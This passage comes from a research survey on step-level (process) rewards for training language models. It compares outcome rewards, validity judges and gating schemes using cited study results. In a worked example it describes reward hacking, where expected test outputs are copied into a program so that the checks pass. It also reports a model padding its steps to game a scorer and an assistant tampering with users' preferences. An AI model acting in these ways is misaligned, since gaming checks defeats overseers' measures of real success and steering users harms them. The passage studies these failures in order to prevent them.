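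The danger comes from steps that change b. Suppose a programming task has a true success rate of 0.30 and the same checker, a set of tests. A genuine repair raises the true rate to 0.55, and the measured rate goes from 0.31 to 0.55. Another step copies the expected outputs of the tests into the program. The program now solves nothing, but the tests always pass, so the measured rate goes from 0.31 to 1.00. The copying step earns +0.69 and the repair +0.24, and the copying step also has the higher absolute score. Neither more rollouts nor a better prover helps, because the same tests check every rollout.

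A wrong answer key reverses the credit, because a valid step towards the true answer then lowers the measured success rate. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

A judge can look for such cases by reading the steps, but its results can depend on whether it has seen the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the 237 solutions and asked them to find the first false step. When the models were also given the correct answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. There was no sign that this helped with the 24 solutions that had a right answer and a false step (a change of −8 points, 95% interval −20 to +3).

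They then told seven of the models that a solution's own wrong answer was the certified one. The models' rate of flagging these solutions was 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases a model had located the error exactly when working without an answer, but in 98 of those it now passed the solution. So a judge that uses a reference answer, as PAPO's and some first-mistake judges do, inherits much of the fault in the answer key.

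Withholding the answer key makes the judge independent of it, but the judgment then depends on how well the model can read the solution. Without the key, the models identified the exact faulty step in only 26% of flawed solutions on average. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the flawless ones.

### What step rewards are for

Researchers disagree about whether the reward for a step should depend on the step being true. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. think it should, so that people can follow and trust the reasoning. Lightman et al. argue that judging steps rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcomes are only a proxy for good behaviour that a model may learn to exploit.

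Uesato and colleagues add an argument about *tampering*, meaning that a system corrupts its own feedback. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction might steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user rates each action separately, a later change in the user's tastes adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't select for such steering. A success rate credits a step with everything that follows from it, so training on it can select for steering. However, rating each action requires someone who understands the steps. Power consumption and area are enough to score a finished chip layout, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

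Lightman and colleagues also have evidence that false steps behind right answers harm training. They trained small reward models on identical solutions labeled in three ways. In the first, a large reward model, itself trained on human step labels, labeled every step. In the second, the same model labeled only the solution as a whole, and in the third, a program checked the final answer. Step labels worked best, and the large model's whole-solution labels clearly beat the answer check. The researchers attribute the gap between those last two to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

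Setlur and colleagues argue against penalising every trivial, repetitive or even incorrect step. In their view, step rewards exist to raise the number of right final answers, and a model may have to write such steps on the way to finding one, so penalising them all could cut off the search. Their gains of six or seven points over outcome-only training support this approach as a way of getting right answers. They did not measure whether the reasoning became more or less sound, so the gains don't show whether a reader can trust the steps.

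A careful definition of error resolves part of the disagreement. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, trying an approach and dropping it when it proves inadequate is not a mistake, but making a false claim along the way is. A validity judge that follows these rules therefore doesn't penalize a model for exploring dead ends. The remaining dispute is over false statements that help the model reach the right answer. There is little reason to forbid them if only the final number matters and the checker is hard to fool, but rewarding them is a mistake if someone will rely on the argument or if the checker can be fooled. Uesato and colleagues take a similar view, recommending outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists.

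### Gating success with a validity judgement

A compromise is to reward a step for raising the success rate only if a judge finds the step valid. In the opening table, the false arithmetic and the lucky guess would then earn zero, and the other credits would stay the same. The rewards would no longer telescope, and the counting solution would total −0.80 instead of +0.08, even though its answer is right. This change of goal is intended, but it also lets the judge's errors affect what the model learns.

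If rewards are summed, excusing valid steps from penalties as well opens the same loop as keeping only positive differences. The model could make the difficult substitution without penalty, abandon it for a reward of +0.30, and start again.

*Every Step Counts* (2026) uses a gate of this kind for agents that write database queries. A step earns a reward for the information it gains only if it passes a hard rule that rejects, for example, faulty tool calls. A program can apply the rule, so the gate takes little compute, but a well-formed call can still rest on bad reasoning.

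Adding the two signals works less well than gating. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) labels each step with its validity plus a discounted reward for the final answer. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a false step three steps before a right answer would still get 0.73. Of the four schemes compared in *ScalePRM* (2025), the worst mixed the average step score, weighted at 40%, with a verdict on the whole solution. Under this scheme, the model padded its solutions by splitting simple operations into many tiny steps. A scheme that applied the judgements selectively reached 44.0% on three mathematics tests, about three points more than one that used only the final verdict.

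A judge can also target a particular fault, such as "miracle steps", which are sudden jumps to the right answer without a derivation. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), the judge scores solutions against criteria written for each problem. Training on these scores produced 71% fewer miracle steps than outcome-only training, and higher accuracy.

All of these judgements use up computing time or data. PAPO needs two processors for its small judge, in addition to eight for training. A larger judge with finer marks raised accuracy from 51.3% to 54.7%, but it needed eight processors of its own and read 9.4 solutions a second. Each update produces 1,024 solutions, about 60% of them correct, so judging the correct ones takes roughly a minute. Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples on which the judge and the rollouts agreed, which meant discarding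 about 60% of the 860,000. A reward model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Agrawal and colleagues gate their step scores, using them only on problems where every attempt fails. By their own measurements, their reward model's scores match correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder collections, where many correct solutions score low. Their method therefore uses step scores mainly on the kind of problem where those scores are least reliable.
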